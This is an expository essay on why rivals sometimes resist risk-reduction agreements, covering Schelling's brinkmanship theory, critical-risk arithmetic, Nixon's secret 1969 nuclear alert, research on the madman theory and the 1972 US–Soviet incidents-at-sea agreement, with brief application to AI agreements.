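# Actors who gain from unpredictability and the limits of AI risk-reduction agreements

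## Using shared danger as a threat, and what risk-reduction agreements assume

A risk-reduction agreement between rivals lowers the chance of an accident or a misreading without reducing either side's capabilities. The best-known example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963. Other agreements require governments to announce missile tests in advance, or set rules for how rival warships behave when they meet. Governments have recently begun to discuss similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), such as pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and a hotline for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

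In principle, risk-reduction agreements reduce accidents for everyone without requiring anyone to give up a weapon or a research program. Yet governments sometimes decline them, or sign them and then leave hotline calls unanswered. Distrust and bureaucratic habit explain part of this, but some parties are also better off with the danger than without it. Some use it to frighten a rival into concessions, some are losing and hope that disruption will improve their position, and others profit from instability.

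In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how one side can use a danger to both sides as a threat. He was writing about nuclear war, and most of the later theory is also about nuclear war.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling was concerned with how to make threats credible. In the 1950s the United States relied on a threat of massive retaliation, under which American bombers might destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked an ally. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, carrying out the threat would have been suicide, so it was hard to believe the United States would do it over a minor provocation. Schelling compared this to a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. The companion will not believe him, but if the man starts rocking the boat so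 that it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, the companion has a reason to row.

That is a threat that leaves something to chance. The man can make it without deciding to drown, by starting something that could end that way and that he does not fully control. The other person can stop it by giving in. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used the example of two mountaineers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump. But either can, as the political scientists Pauly and McDermott retell it, step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel, and the climber who can bear less risk will give way. In the 1960 book, Schelling describes the edge as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, where neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how likely a slip is. He defines brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of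 a recognizable risk of war", a risk that its creator does not completely control.

In his clearest example, a government builds a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a small, publicly known chance of setting off total war. The government proves to its rival that the box will run until the rival complies and that nobody can switch it off sooner. A small chance works better than a large one because the danger lasts from the moment the box starts until the rival complies. At 1% a week, a rival that takes four weeks exposes both sides to about a 4% chance of war. At 50% a week, that chance would be about 94%, too high for any sane government to start the machine.

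Real governments have to get the effect by cruder means. As Schelling says, a government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do things that leave everyone a little less sure that matters will stay under control. His examples include introducing new weapons, taking on headstrong allies, harassing the other side and adopting a menacing posture. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

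Unpredictability of this sort is different from vagueness. A government that says it might or might not retaliate keeps the choice for itself. Its rival will guess that it will choose not to when the time comes, and Schelling thought that such talk looks like a bluff. But if the government has troops so close to a possible fight that it may be unable to stay out, neither side knows whether it will fight. A leader's temperament can also create doubt. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that it does not always help to be thought fully rational and in control of oneself. The madman theory extends this idea, holding that a leader who seems irrational or out of control can make extreme threats believable.

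Schelling notes that a government is unlikely to tell an enemy that it lacks full control over its own actions, let alone that this is an integral part of its strategy. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a government rejects a safety measure because it wants the danger. The government will give another reason, such as sovereignty or the other side's bad faith, and that reason may be partly true.

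### Cuba in 1962 and the hotline of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The blockade could not remove the missiles already on the island, but it put pressure on Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, by creating a risk that American and Soviet crews would start shooting at each other.

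Unplanned events then added to the danger. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and the fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. A Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars, which technicians had hastily turned to face south, were prone to false alarms of incoming missiles. Pauly and McDermott use these incidents to show how leaders can seem to lose control of a crisis.

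Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to take American missiles out of Turkey, so the outcome doesn't clearly show which side could stand more risk. There is better evidence that the Americans practiced brinkmanship. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, that they accepted some risk of it, and that they consciously used the risk to narrow Soviet options. The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, cites these findings as a good fit with Schelling's account. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with moves on both sides.

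During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teletype link, which opened that August. If a spy plane strays off course, a leader can use the link to tell the other side within minutes that it was an accident.

Both governments wanted the hotline, which fits the usual view that everybody prefers fewer accidents. But they may also have accepted it because it left them free to keep using the means of pressure they still wanted, including blockades, mobilization and threats.

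### How much risk a party will bear

A party's resolve is how much risk of disaster it will accept before it yields. A little arithmetic turns this into a number. Suppose that a party that stands firm wins a prize worth *v*, unless disaster strikes, in which case it loses *d*. Disaster has probability *r*, and yielding pays 0. Standing firm is then worth, on average,

(1 − *r*)*v* − *rd*

which is more than zero only when *r* is below *v*/(*v* + *d*). That fraction is the party's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which standing firm is still worth more than yielding.

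Suppose two parties to a dispute would each lose 990 in a disaster. The prize is worth 10 to one party, so its critical risk is 10/(10 + 990), or 1%. The prize is worth 110 to the other, so its critical risk is 110/(110 + 990), or 10%.

| | Critical risk | Standing firm at a 2% risk | Standing firm at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake (*v* = 10) | 1% | −10 | +5 |
| Large stake (*v* = 110) | 10% | +88 | +104.5 |

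The party with the large stake takes a step that creates a 2% chance of disaster. The party with the small stake expects −10 from standing firm and 0 from yielding, so it yields. Then somebody proposes a sensible safety measure, perhaps a rule that keeps ships apart, which would cap the risk anyone can create at 0.5%. Under that cap, the party with the small stake does better by standing firm, so the other party can no longer use the danger to make it yield.

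That party would be worse off accepting the measure. Even if it had to run the full 2% risk to get its way, the cap would lower its chance of losing 990 by only 1.5 percentage points, which is worth about 15 in expectation, and it would give up a prize worth 110. So it has a reason to refuse, even though it fears the disaster as much as its opponent does. The benefit of frightening the other side into concessions is called coercive gain, and a safety measure that works can take it away.

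The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure the harm from a nuclear war or a runaway AI system in the same units as the loss of an island or a tariff. But they do show what the answer depends on. Powell uses a fuller formula that includes the harm from yielding, *s*, such as humiliation or loss of office. Critical risk becomes (*v* + *s*)/(*v* + *d*). If *s* is 20 for the party with the small stake, its critical risk rises from 1% to 3%, and the 2% step fails. Pride can protect a party from this kind of pressure, but it can also get both sides killed.

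The cap also has to apply to the total risk. If it limits each step to 0.5% but lets a party repeat the step, three rounds add up to about 1.5%, which is again more than the party with the small stake will accept.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

The table assumes that each party can see the other's stake. If that were true, there would be no crises. In Powell's model, where resolve means critical risk, the less resolute state knows that it will eventually have to give in. It is better off giving in at the start and avoiding the danger along the way, so it never makes the challenge. The same holds if neither side knows the exact figures but both know which state is more resolute.

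When it is clear which state is more resolute, that state wins concessions without anybody raising an alarm, so the relationship looks calm and seems not to need a safety measure. An agreement that capped risk would still take away the more resolute state's advantage.

Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the tougher one. Powell describes them as an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that would hold out longer wins, but both sides bear the risk that had built up when the loser quit. If a state raises the limit on the risk it will run, the other side is more likely to quit first, but events are also more likely to get out of hand before anyone quits. The best limit balances these two effects and is well below the state's critical risk. In Powell's worked case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose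 own critical risk is exactly 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

Critical risk is the most risk a leader will accept, and cautious leaders stay far below it. Powell stresses this because critics had taken brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to run risks. Leaders can hate running risks and still do so because they hate backing down even more.

In the model, a state also does better on average when others believe it is tough, because they press it less hard. One might infer that a dialogue in which each side explains what it really cares about should make crises rarer, by clarifying whose resolve is greater, but would hurt a government whose reputation for toughness exceeds its real resolve.

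Powell reports that Barry Nalebuff showed, in a model of this kind, that the total risk the two sides run does not depend on how quickly a crisis grows dangerous, because they quit sooner when the danger builds faster. A safety measure that only makes each day of a crisis safer may therefore lead them to hold out for more days. A cap on the total risk would avoid this problem, but a determined party would refuse it.

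The other result concerns how well shared danger works as a threat. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) gave critical risk a firmer basis in game theory (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction). *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) looked at crises in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve, and concluded that the usual description of brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading. The state with the greatest resolve may not prevail, and more resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. A government that keeps its freedom to frighten people may therefore be overestimating what it will gain from it.

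### Gaining from disorder without frightening anyone

Using shared danger to coerce a rival works only if the rival notices the danger and cares about it, but a party that is behind can benefit from disorder even if nobody notices it.

Suppose one of two rivals expects to finish 10 points behind, and the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that expectation. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the trailing party wins only if it finishes at least two standard deviations above its expected result, which has a chance of about 2%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it needs only half a standard deviation, and its chance rises to about 31%. The leader's chance falls from about 98% to 69%. The trailing party still expects to finish 10 points behind, so its chance has improved only because it made the race harder to predict.

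Catch-up gain is the benefit from unpredictability to a party that is behind and would lose if events ran as expected. More unpredictability raises that party's chance of winning, but the chance always stays below one half. The gain also depends on the prize going to whoever finishes first. If payoffs are proportional to points instead, a wider spread of outcomes adds as much potential loss as potential winnings, so the trailing party gains nothing on average. People who trail in AI therefore have a reason to dislike rules that keep the race orderly if they believe the leader will take everything, but not if they expect a decent second place.

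The gamble is not always foolish. Pauly and McDermott recount that Japan's leaders knew attacking Pearl Harbor was a tremendous risk but believed it was their country's best chance of survival. General Hideki Tojo compared the decision to leaping blindly from a temple veranda.

Turbulence income is money or influence that a party earns from uncertainty, whoever wins the dispute. An arms dealer with customers on both sides earns it, and so does a mediator whom people call only in times of trouble.

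### What risk-reduction agreements assume

People who design risk-reduction agreements usually assume that the danger comes from misunderstanding and that nobody has chosen it. Schelling also wrote the classic account of that danger, in the chapter after the one on threats. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

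Schelling assigns payoffs to a version with two armed states. If neither attacks, each gets 1, the best result for both. If both attack, each gets 0. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim loses 0.5. He also adds a chance that a state attacks when it should not, through error or irrationality. When that chance is 20% on each side, the expected payoff is 0.64 for restraint and 0.4 for a first strike, so both hold back. At 80%, it is 0.04 for restraint and 0.1 for a first strike, and both attack purely out of fear. With these payoffs, the tipping point is 50%.

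People who hold this view will find risk-reduction measures very appealing. They expect a notification or a phone call to lower the chance of error and leave both sides better off, so the only open questions they see are technical, such as who staffs the line, which tests require notice, and how much notice to give.

The householder wants the chance of an accident to be as low as possible, but the man in the rowing boat needs it to be high enough to worry his companion. Most real rivals are in both positions at once. In 1962, each superpower feared an accidental war and also used that fear to put pressure on the other. An agreement that addresses only the fear will overlook how its signatories use it to threaten each other.

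A second complication arises even if everyone signs in good faith. Political scientists call it the stability–instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If both sides are confident that a quarrel will never go nuclear, small wars and provocations become safer to start, so making the worst outcome less likely may make lesser conflicts more common.

In Powell's 2015 model of the paradox, a state that brings more military power to a dispute also raises the risk of catastrophe. The more likely it is that the defender has the greater resolve, the less power a challenger uses. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the risk instead grows with the length of a conventional war, because a longer war leaves more chances for something to go wrong. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning the conventional fight. Per unit of time, the war can end conventionally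 at a rate of α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α sets the pace, or in an accidental nuclear exchange at a rate of *n*. The probability that it ends in the exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and *n* = 0.1, an even fight (*p* = 0.5) has a 2.4% chance of ending in nuclear war, while a lopsided one (*p* = 0.9) has a 0.9% chance because it is over sooner. This gives states a reason to hit hard and finish quickly, which is how Schram explains the Soviet repression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. Earlier theory would have predicted restraint.

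In these terms, a good safety measure reduces *n*. Whether that helps depends on what was preventing conflict. If a challenger held back because war would be terrible for it, making war safer makes a challenge more tempting. If the defender's willingness to fight was in doubt, making war safer makes its promise to fight more believable and the challenger more careful. Schram finds both effects and gives the paradox only qualified support. Reducing accidents and reducing conflict are different goals, and an agreement can serve one at the expense of the other.

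### Do leaders ever lose control?

All of this rests on Schelling's claim that events can escape the people who set them going, which historians have long doubted. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's work, begins with the most serious version of the doubt, Trachtenberg's. He argued that the belief in accidental war relies to an extraordinary degree on the crisis of July 1914, when mobilization plans supposedly dragged Europe into a war that its statesmen could no longer stop. He found little in the record to support this. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on peace after weeks of strain and let events take their course, which was "only an abdication of control". Other scholars dispute this reading of 1914.

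The objection matters because a threat of shared danger isn't credible if a rival knows the leader can always stop at the last moment. Trachtenberg also disliked that the theory lets politicians blame impersonal forces for wars they chose.

His findings on Cuba are in some tension with this, because in that case he found officials who believed in the danger and used it. The two can be reconciled if the control that matters is a leader's self-control, which is roughly what Pauly and McDermott argue. They accept that leaders nearly always still have a choice. An accidental explosion, for example, does not start a nuclear war unless somebody decides to answer it. They would replace Schelling's smooth slope with a cliff full of ledges, where a climber who falls can usually stop and think. But people under extreme stress choose badly, and nobody can foresee how, including the person choosing.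 This uncertainty about leaders' decisions frightens a rival as much as uncertainty from pure chance would.

They trace the risk to three sources. The first is accidents, which put leaders in situations nobody planned, as when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988. The second is a failure of self-control, when a leader panics, lashes out in anger or acts on a false alarm. The third is a loss of control over other people, such as an officer with authority to fire or an enemy who has the next move in a limited war. A hotline can help a lot with a false alarm by supplying the missing facts, but much less with a leader who has the facts and is furious. If Trachtenberg is right and the real danger is a leader who stops trying, better communication helps only as far as someone on the other end can talk him out of it.

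Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, asks whether such threats achieve anything. Leaders tend to overrate how united and competent their enemies are, so they mistake accidents for deliberate acts and miss the message that things are out of hand. By relying on chance, a leader also shows that he is unwilling to threaten outright. And a leader who convinces others that he is mad cannot also convince them that he will behave once they comply, so they have little reason to comply. Rovner finds it hard to name successes and suggests that these threats may produce neither leverage nor escalation.

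Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but reply that the net effect is still unclear, and the historical record isn't enough to settle it. They count about twenty nuclear crises, depending on what one includes, and one nuclear war, in 1945, before there was a rival to bargain with in this way. The absence of nuclear war since then is consistent with brinkmanship working, with it having no effect, and with luck.

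Rovner may well be right about the leverage, but that does not mean the refusals will stop. A government refuses a cap on danger because it believes the danger is useful to it, and that belief can be wrong. Richard Nixon believed something similar in October 1969, when he put American nuclear forces on a secret alert.

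## Nixon's secret nuclear alert, October 1969

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 having promised to end the Vietnam War, which he did not expect to win on the battlefield. He wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam together, and the South's government to survive for at least a few years afterward, but North Vietnam's negotiators in Paris would not agree. Nixon thought the Soviet Union could change their minds. In February he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there.

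Nixon meant to frighten Moscow into using that influence. During the 1968 campaign he had described his madman theory to his aide H. R. Haldeman. His people would let word slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that they could not restrain him when he was angry, and that "he has his hand on the nuclear button" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Nixon's Madman Strategy*, 2005).

### Where the idea came from

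Nixon had learned to trust such threats as Dwight Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower believed that he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. When he told this story to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, State Department staff looked for the warning and found only that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the Indians that the United States would probably fight harder if the talks failed, and that the conflict might spread. Nobody knows whether the message reached Beijing. In *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball (2022) give more weight to Stalin's death, American conventional bombing and a softening of the Communist position in the talks.

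Nixon also admired Nikita Khrushchev for scaring people with his rashness. Academics had studied the same tactic. In the History News Network article *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, Kimball writes that Daniel Ellsberg lectured on blackmail and madness to Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar in 1959. Kimball does not think Schelling, Ellsberg or Kissinger recommended the tactic in those years. Kissinger had warned in a 1957 book that an ambiguous threat might lead an enemy to conclude the United States would not resist at all. He changed his mind after he became Nixon's national security adviser.

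### From feints to an alert

The White House began with smaller feints. In the spring of 1969, Navy aircraft practiced laying mines in Subic Bay in the Philippines so that Hanoi would think the United States was about to mine Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The feint did not intimidate Hanoi, but it alarmed two Senate investigators, who learned in August that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the bay and suspected that Nixon was about to widen the war.

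In July Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that he would resort to "any means necessary" unless the talks produced a solution by November 1. On September 27, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Nixon telephoned by prior arrangement so that Kissinger could pass on the message that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks. Meanwhile, Kissinger's staff were planning a heavy attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook. A planning paper from mid-September listed nuclear strikes on three mountain passes into Laos and on two railroads to China, according to Burr and Kimball's *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger* (2015).

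Nixon then called off the attack. Antiwar groups had announced national demonstrations for October 15 and mid-November, and he feared that bombing between the two would inflame the protests. The National Security Archive, a research group that gets secret government documents released, emphasizes this reason in *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also opposed the military's version of the plan. He told Nixon on October 8 that the United States could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result.

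This left Nixon with a deadline he had set and no longer meant to enforce. Decades later the historian Jeremi Suri asked Kissinger why the administration had ordered a nuclear alert. According to Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, Kissinger replied that something had to be done to back up the threats.

### What the forces did

On October 9, Kissinger's office asked the Pentagon for military actions that would convince Moscow the United States was preparing for anything that might happen around November 1. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the first orders within two days. His message to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, called for actions "discernible to the Soviets" that "should not be threatening" (National Security Archive, *Increased Readiness Posture*). Laird's plan, also held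 by the National Security Archive, added that the actions needed a plausible explanation for the public. The Pentagon named the operation the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test and left the official alert level (DEFCON) unchanged.

| October 1969 | Main actions |
|---|---|
| 13–17 | Bombers stop training flights, and more of them go on alert on the ground |
| 18–24 | Bombers fly again; the Navy prepares to keep as many missile submarines at sea as it can and shadows Soviet merchant ships |
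| 25–30 | Bombers stop training flights again |
| 27–30 | B-52 bombers fly with nuclear weapons on board (Operation Giant Lance) |
| 30 | The Joint Chiefs end the test |

Stopping training flights frees bombers for alert duty, and a foreign intelligence service can notice the change. Strategic Air Command left out its land-based missiles because they were always on high alert, so including them would not have signaled anything new. On October 20, the destroyer *Orleck* followed the Soviet freighter *Svirsk* and used a small drone to film the crew noticing that they were being followed.

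Eighteen B-52s took off on October 27 for 18-hour flights, refueling in midair. Suri describes them racing toward the Soviet Union, but the order that Burr and Kimball (2002) published in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* sent them to circle over eastern Alaska. The order is the better evidence for the route, and circling there would have been a milder signal than flying toward the Soviet Union.

### What Moscow noticed

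American intelligence watched for a reaction and found little. Wheeler reported on October 22 that the Soviet navy had noticed American ships moving in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs kept the ships there so the Soviets would keep noticing them. The CIA's list of possible reactions included Soviet ships that had reversed course in the Red Sea. The government still withholds most of that list because it came from intercepted communications. On October 27, the CIA told Kissinger that it saw no sign of acute Soviet concern and no reaction in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*.

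Burr and Kimball found no mention of the alert in the memoirs of Soviet officials such as Dobrynin. They conclude that it changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris. A threat strong enough to change Soviet policy would probably have left some trace, though with many files still closed, the lack of evidence does not prove that nobody in Moscow noticed the alert.

If Soviet officers did notice the alert, they could easily have read it as a warning to leave China alone, not as a signal about Vietnam. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in March 1969, and Moscow was using veiled military threats to push Beijing into talks. Documents at the National Security Archive include a conversation in which a KGB officer asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

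Some Americans have read it that way too. State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not say for certain why Nixon ordered the alert, and they gave deterring an attack on China as one of two possible reasons. The evidence that it was about Vietnam is stronger. The planning papers refer to the November 1 deadline, and Haldeman wrote in his diary on October 17 that Kissinger was sending signals around the world to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. Kissinger had been pressing Dobrynin about Vietnam for months, but Moscow had to connect those talks to scattered ship movements and grounded aircraft without any public statement. Burr and Kimball add that Moscow may have found the alert pointless because the two superpowers were not in a crisis.

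The senders could misread signals too. When Dobrynin asked for a meeting with Nixon, Kissinger told Haldeman that it might be the big break on Vietnam. On October 20 he put the odds of success at 30% in a call at 11:10 a.m. and 10% in another at 12:30 p.m., according to the editors' notes to Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*.

### The risk of an accident

The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1968. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) explains that it stopped after several accidents. In the last one, at Thule in Greenland, a burning B-52 crashed with four nuclear bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium around the wreck. In 1969, Giant Lance put armed bombers back in the air. Each refueling brought a tanker carrying up to 150 tons of fuel within a few yards of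 a plane loaded with nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a yearly war game in which senior officials rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Intelligence officials worried that the Soviets might pick up a practice order for a nuclear strike while seeing real American forces preparing and going silent. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the war game to officials in the Washington area.

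The commanders did not know the purpose of the orders they were carrying out. Strategic Air Command's officers guessed that the test had to do with Vietnam. On November 6, a week after it ended, Wheeler wrote to Laird that he could not judge its success because its objectives were unknown, and suggested that at least the two of them be told the objectives next time. For a meeting on October 20, Laird's staff had prepared a list of questions, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that included whether the Soviets or North Vietnamese were noticing the tests and whether the risks were manageable.

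Officers who do not know an operation's purpose cannot tell which parts matter or how far to go. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) made the first close study of how this affected Nixon's orders. Some officials resisted the orders, ignored them or obeyed them only in part, while some commanders carried them out more vigorously because it suited their own organizations. Sagan and Suri write in their abstract that the alert was only "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. Wheeler, for instance, dropped the shadowing of Soviet ships to save money until Kissinger's office had it restored. Any message Moscow received was therefore shaped partly by Nixon and partly by the American military's habits and budgets.

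Sagan and Suri call the result "the worst of all worlds" because the alert was both ineffective and dangerous. The planners chose visible actions that would not alarm Moscow, and ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk of incidents. The remaining dangers, such as a collision during refueling, would not have made Soviet leaders worry for their own side.

### Does it help to look mad?

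Kissinger defended the operation as a warning that planners had designed to be safe, and he argued that firm resolve is essential. The argument has some logic. Suppose Nixon valued Soviet help in Vietnam at 1 unit and avoiding a nuclear war at 10,000. If the alert had a 10% chance of securing that help, it would have been worth trying as long as it added less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of war. Kissinger seems to have thought that the added risk was close to zero, but the White House was badly placed to judge that risk because it had not told its own commanders the purpose of the alert.

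The alert was also a poor test of the madman theory. It was secret and low-key, and it took place outside a crisis. Nixon wanted Moscow to do something it may not have been able to do, since he and Kissinger greatly overestimated its influence over Hanoi. The alert's failure is therefore little evidence of how a more conspicuous threat would have worked against a target able to comply. Kimball thinks the theory failed for Nixon but accepts that it has worked for some rulers and conquerors. If Pauly and McDermott are right that leaders choose badly under stress, a rival has some reason to fear a leader who seems unstable.

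Nixon and Kissinger kept using the method. During the Jordan crisis of September 1970, Nixon told reporters that it was no bad thing if Moscow thought he might act irrationally. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Kissinger and other officials raised the alert to DEFCON 3 after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said he might send troops to the Middle East. Nixon took no part in the decision because he was drunk. Burr and Kimball think Brezhnev was bluffing, and report that the Soviets were disconcerted but did not react.

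In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguished leaders who calculate sensibly but care about something to an extreme degree from leaders who don't weigh consequences at all. She also distinguished madness that people see as limited to one issue from madness they see as part of the leader's character. Comparing Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that extreme preferences on a single issue help most in bargaining.

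In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), McManus used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, and compared how they fared in disputes. The reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. It sometimes also hurt in a crisis, though it may have helped under some conditions. The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, since journalists may call a leader mad because he is often in disputes.

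An experiment avoids that problem by assigning the reputation at random, as Joshua Schwartz did in five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). He found that apparent madness gave a leader a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but significantly hurt the leader with the public at home. These results are more favorable to the theory than those of most earlier work. However, survey respondents risk nothing in an invented crisis, and governments facing a real one may behave differently.

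### Why the promise matters too

Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), argue that madman behavior fails because the leader's assurances lose credibility. Rovner made a similar objection to chance-based threats, and simple arithmetic shows why it matters. A government facing a threat compares the danger of resisting with the danger of giving in. Suppose it would lose 20 by giving in and 1,000 in an attack.

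| How the target sees the threatening leader | Chance of attack if it resists | Chance of attack if it gives in | Expected loss avoided by giving in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sane | 4% | 1% | 30 | Gives in |
| Mad in general | 12% | 11% | 10 | Resists |
| Mad about this issue only | 12% | 1% | 110 | Gives in |

In these invented figures, the generally mad leader is three times as dangerous to resist as the sane one, but he gets nothing because giving in barely makes the target safer. A leader who seems mad about only one issue does best, which fits McManus's argument. The example also shows a weakness in Nixon's version. He wanted Moscow to think he was obsessed with communism, and a communist government could hardly expect one concession on Vietnam to end that obsession.

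A risk-reduction agreement is even harder for such a leader because it consists almost entirely of assurances. Each party has to believe that the other will give notice, answer the phone or keep its ships at a distance even when it is angry. A reputation for madness makes those promises less credible, so a careful partner will ask for more terms that it can verify itself.

If the two governments had already agreed to tell each other about unusual nuclear activity and the reason for it, Nixon could have complied in 1969 only by telling Moscow what he was hiding from the American public, allies and his own commanders. Moscow could easily have mistaken the unexplained alert for a signal about China. A public explanation would have made the signal much clearer, but it might have set off the protests that he had canceled the bombing to avoid.

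Soviet leaders signed major agreements with Nixon in 1972, including one on incidents between warships at sea. Either the madman act had not convinced them, or they thought some of his promises were worth having anyway.

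## The US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972

On May 25, 1972, during Nixon's visit to Moscow, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, head of the Soviet Navy, signed an agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas (INCSEA). For years, ships and aircraft of the two navies had been deliberately endangering each other. Both navies accepted rules against this even though they gained from it.

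### Games of chicken

In the 1950s the most dangerous encounters were in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate Soviet radars. Each side shot down some of the other's aircraft, and more than 100 airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*. Satellites took over much of this work after 1960. In 1960 an American submarine fired a ballistic missile from under water, and the Soviet Union began to build up its navy in response, starting with spy ships disguised as trawlers. These ships followed American aircraft carriers and often got in their way.

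By the late 1960s warships were doing the same. One ship would shoulder another, steering alongside it until it had to turn away or collide. Pilots flew low over ships. Crews aimed guns at passing ships or shone searchlights at their bridges, which could dazzle the officers steering.

A carrier has to hold a steady course to launch and land aircraft, so a Soviet ship that crossed its path could disrupt flying without firing a shot. Following closely also gave the Soviets the best view of how the Americans worked. American fighters flew up alongside Soviet bombers that came out to practice against the fleet. Either side made a small coercive gain when it forced the other to turn away.

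As long as the Soviet ships were unarmed trawlers, a collision was unlikely to start a fight. The possible loss was greater when both sides had armed warships. Risking a collision is worthwhile for a captain only if its probability is below the critical risk, *v*/(*v* + *d*), where *v* is the value of making the other captain turn away and *d* is the loss from a collision. If *v* is 1 and *d* is 9, the critical risk is 10%. If the collision could start a battle and *d* is 990, the critical risk falls to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the possible gain did stay small while the danger grew.

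In 1967 American and Soviet warships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed after buzzing American ships in the Norwegian Sea. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* that the United States had proposed talks that March, but further approaches in 1968 went unanswered. Moscow accepted in November 1970. McKinney writes that Soviet leaders apparently feared that their young and inexperienced naval officers might rashly set off a superpower showdown. Pauly and McDermott count loss of control over subordinates among the sources of nuclear risk, and on McKinney's account the Soviet government saw that risk in its own fleet and wanted to reduce it.

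### Rules that needed little trust

According to Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it out of the political limelight. The text fills only four pages of a yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most of the rules of conduct correspond to something crews had been doing.

| Earlier practice | Rule |
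|---|---|
| Shouldering, or cutting through a group of ships | Stay "well clear", and do not hinder a formation's movements |
| Following ships to spy on them | Allowed, at a distance that avoids the risk of collision |
| Mock attacks | Do not aim weapons at passing ships or simulate attacks from the air |
| Dazzling the bridge | Do not shine searchlights or other powerful lights at it |
| Buzzing | Approach with "the greatest caution and prudence", and perform no aerobatics over ships |
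| Obstructing carriers | Keep clear of ships that are launching or landing aircraft |

The agreement leaves spying legal, so neither navy had to give up the main benefit of following the other. It also builds on the international rules for preventing collisions, which every captain already knew and which neither side could suspect the other of writing to its own advantage.

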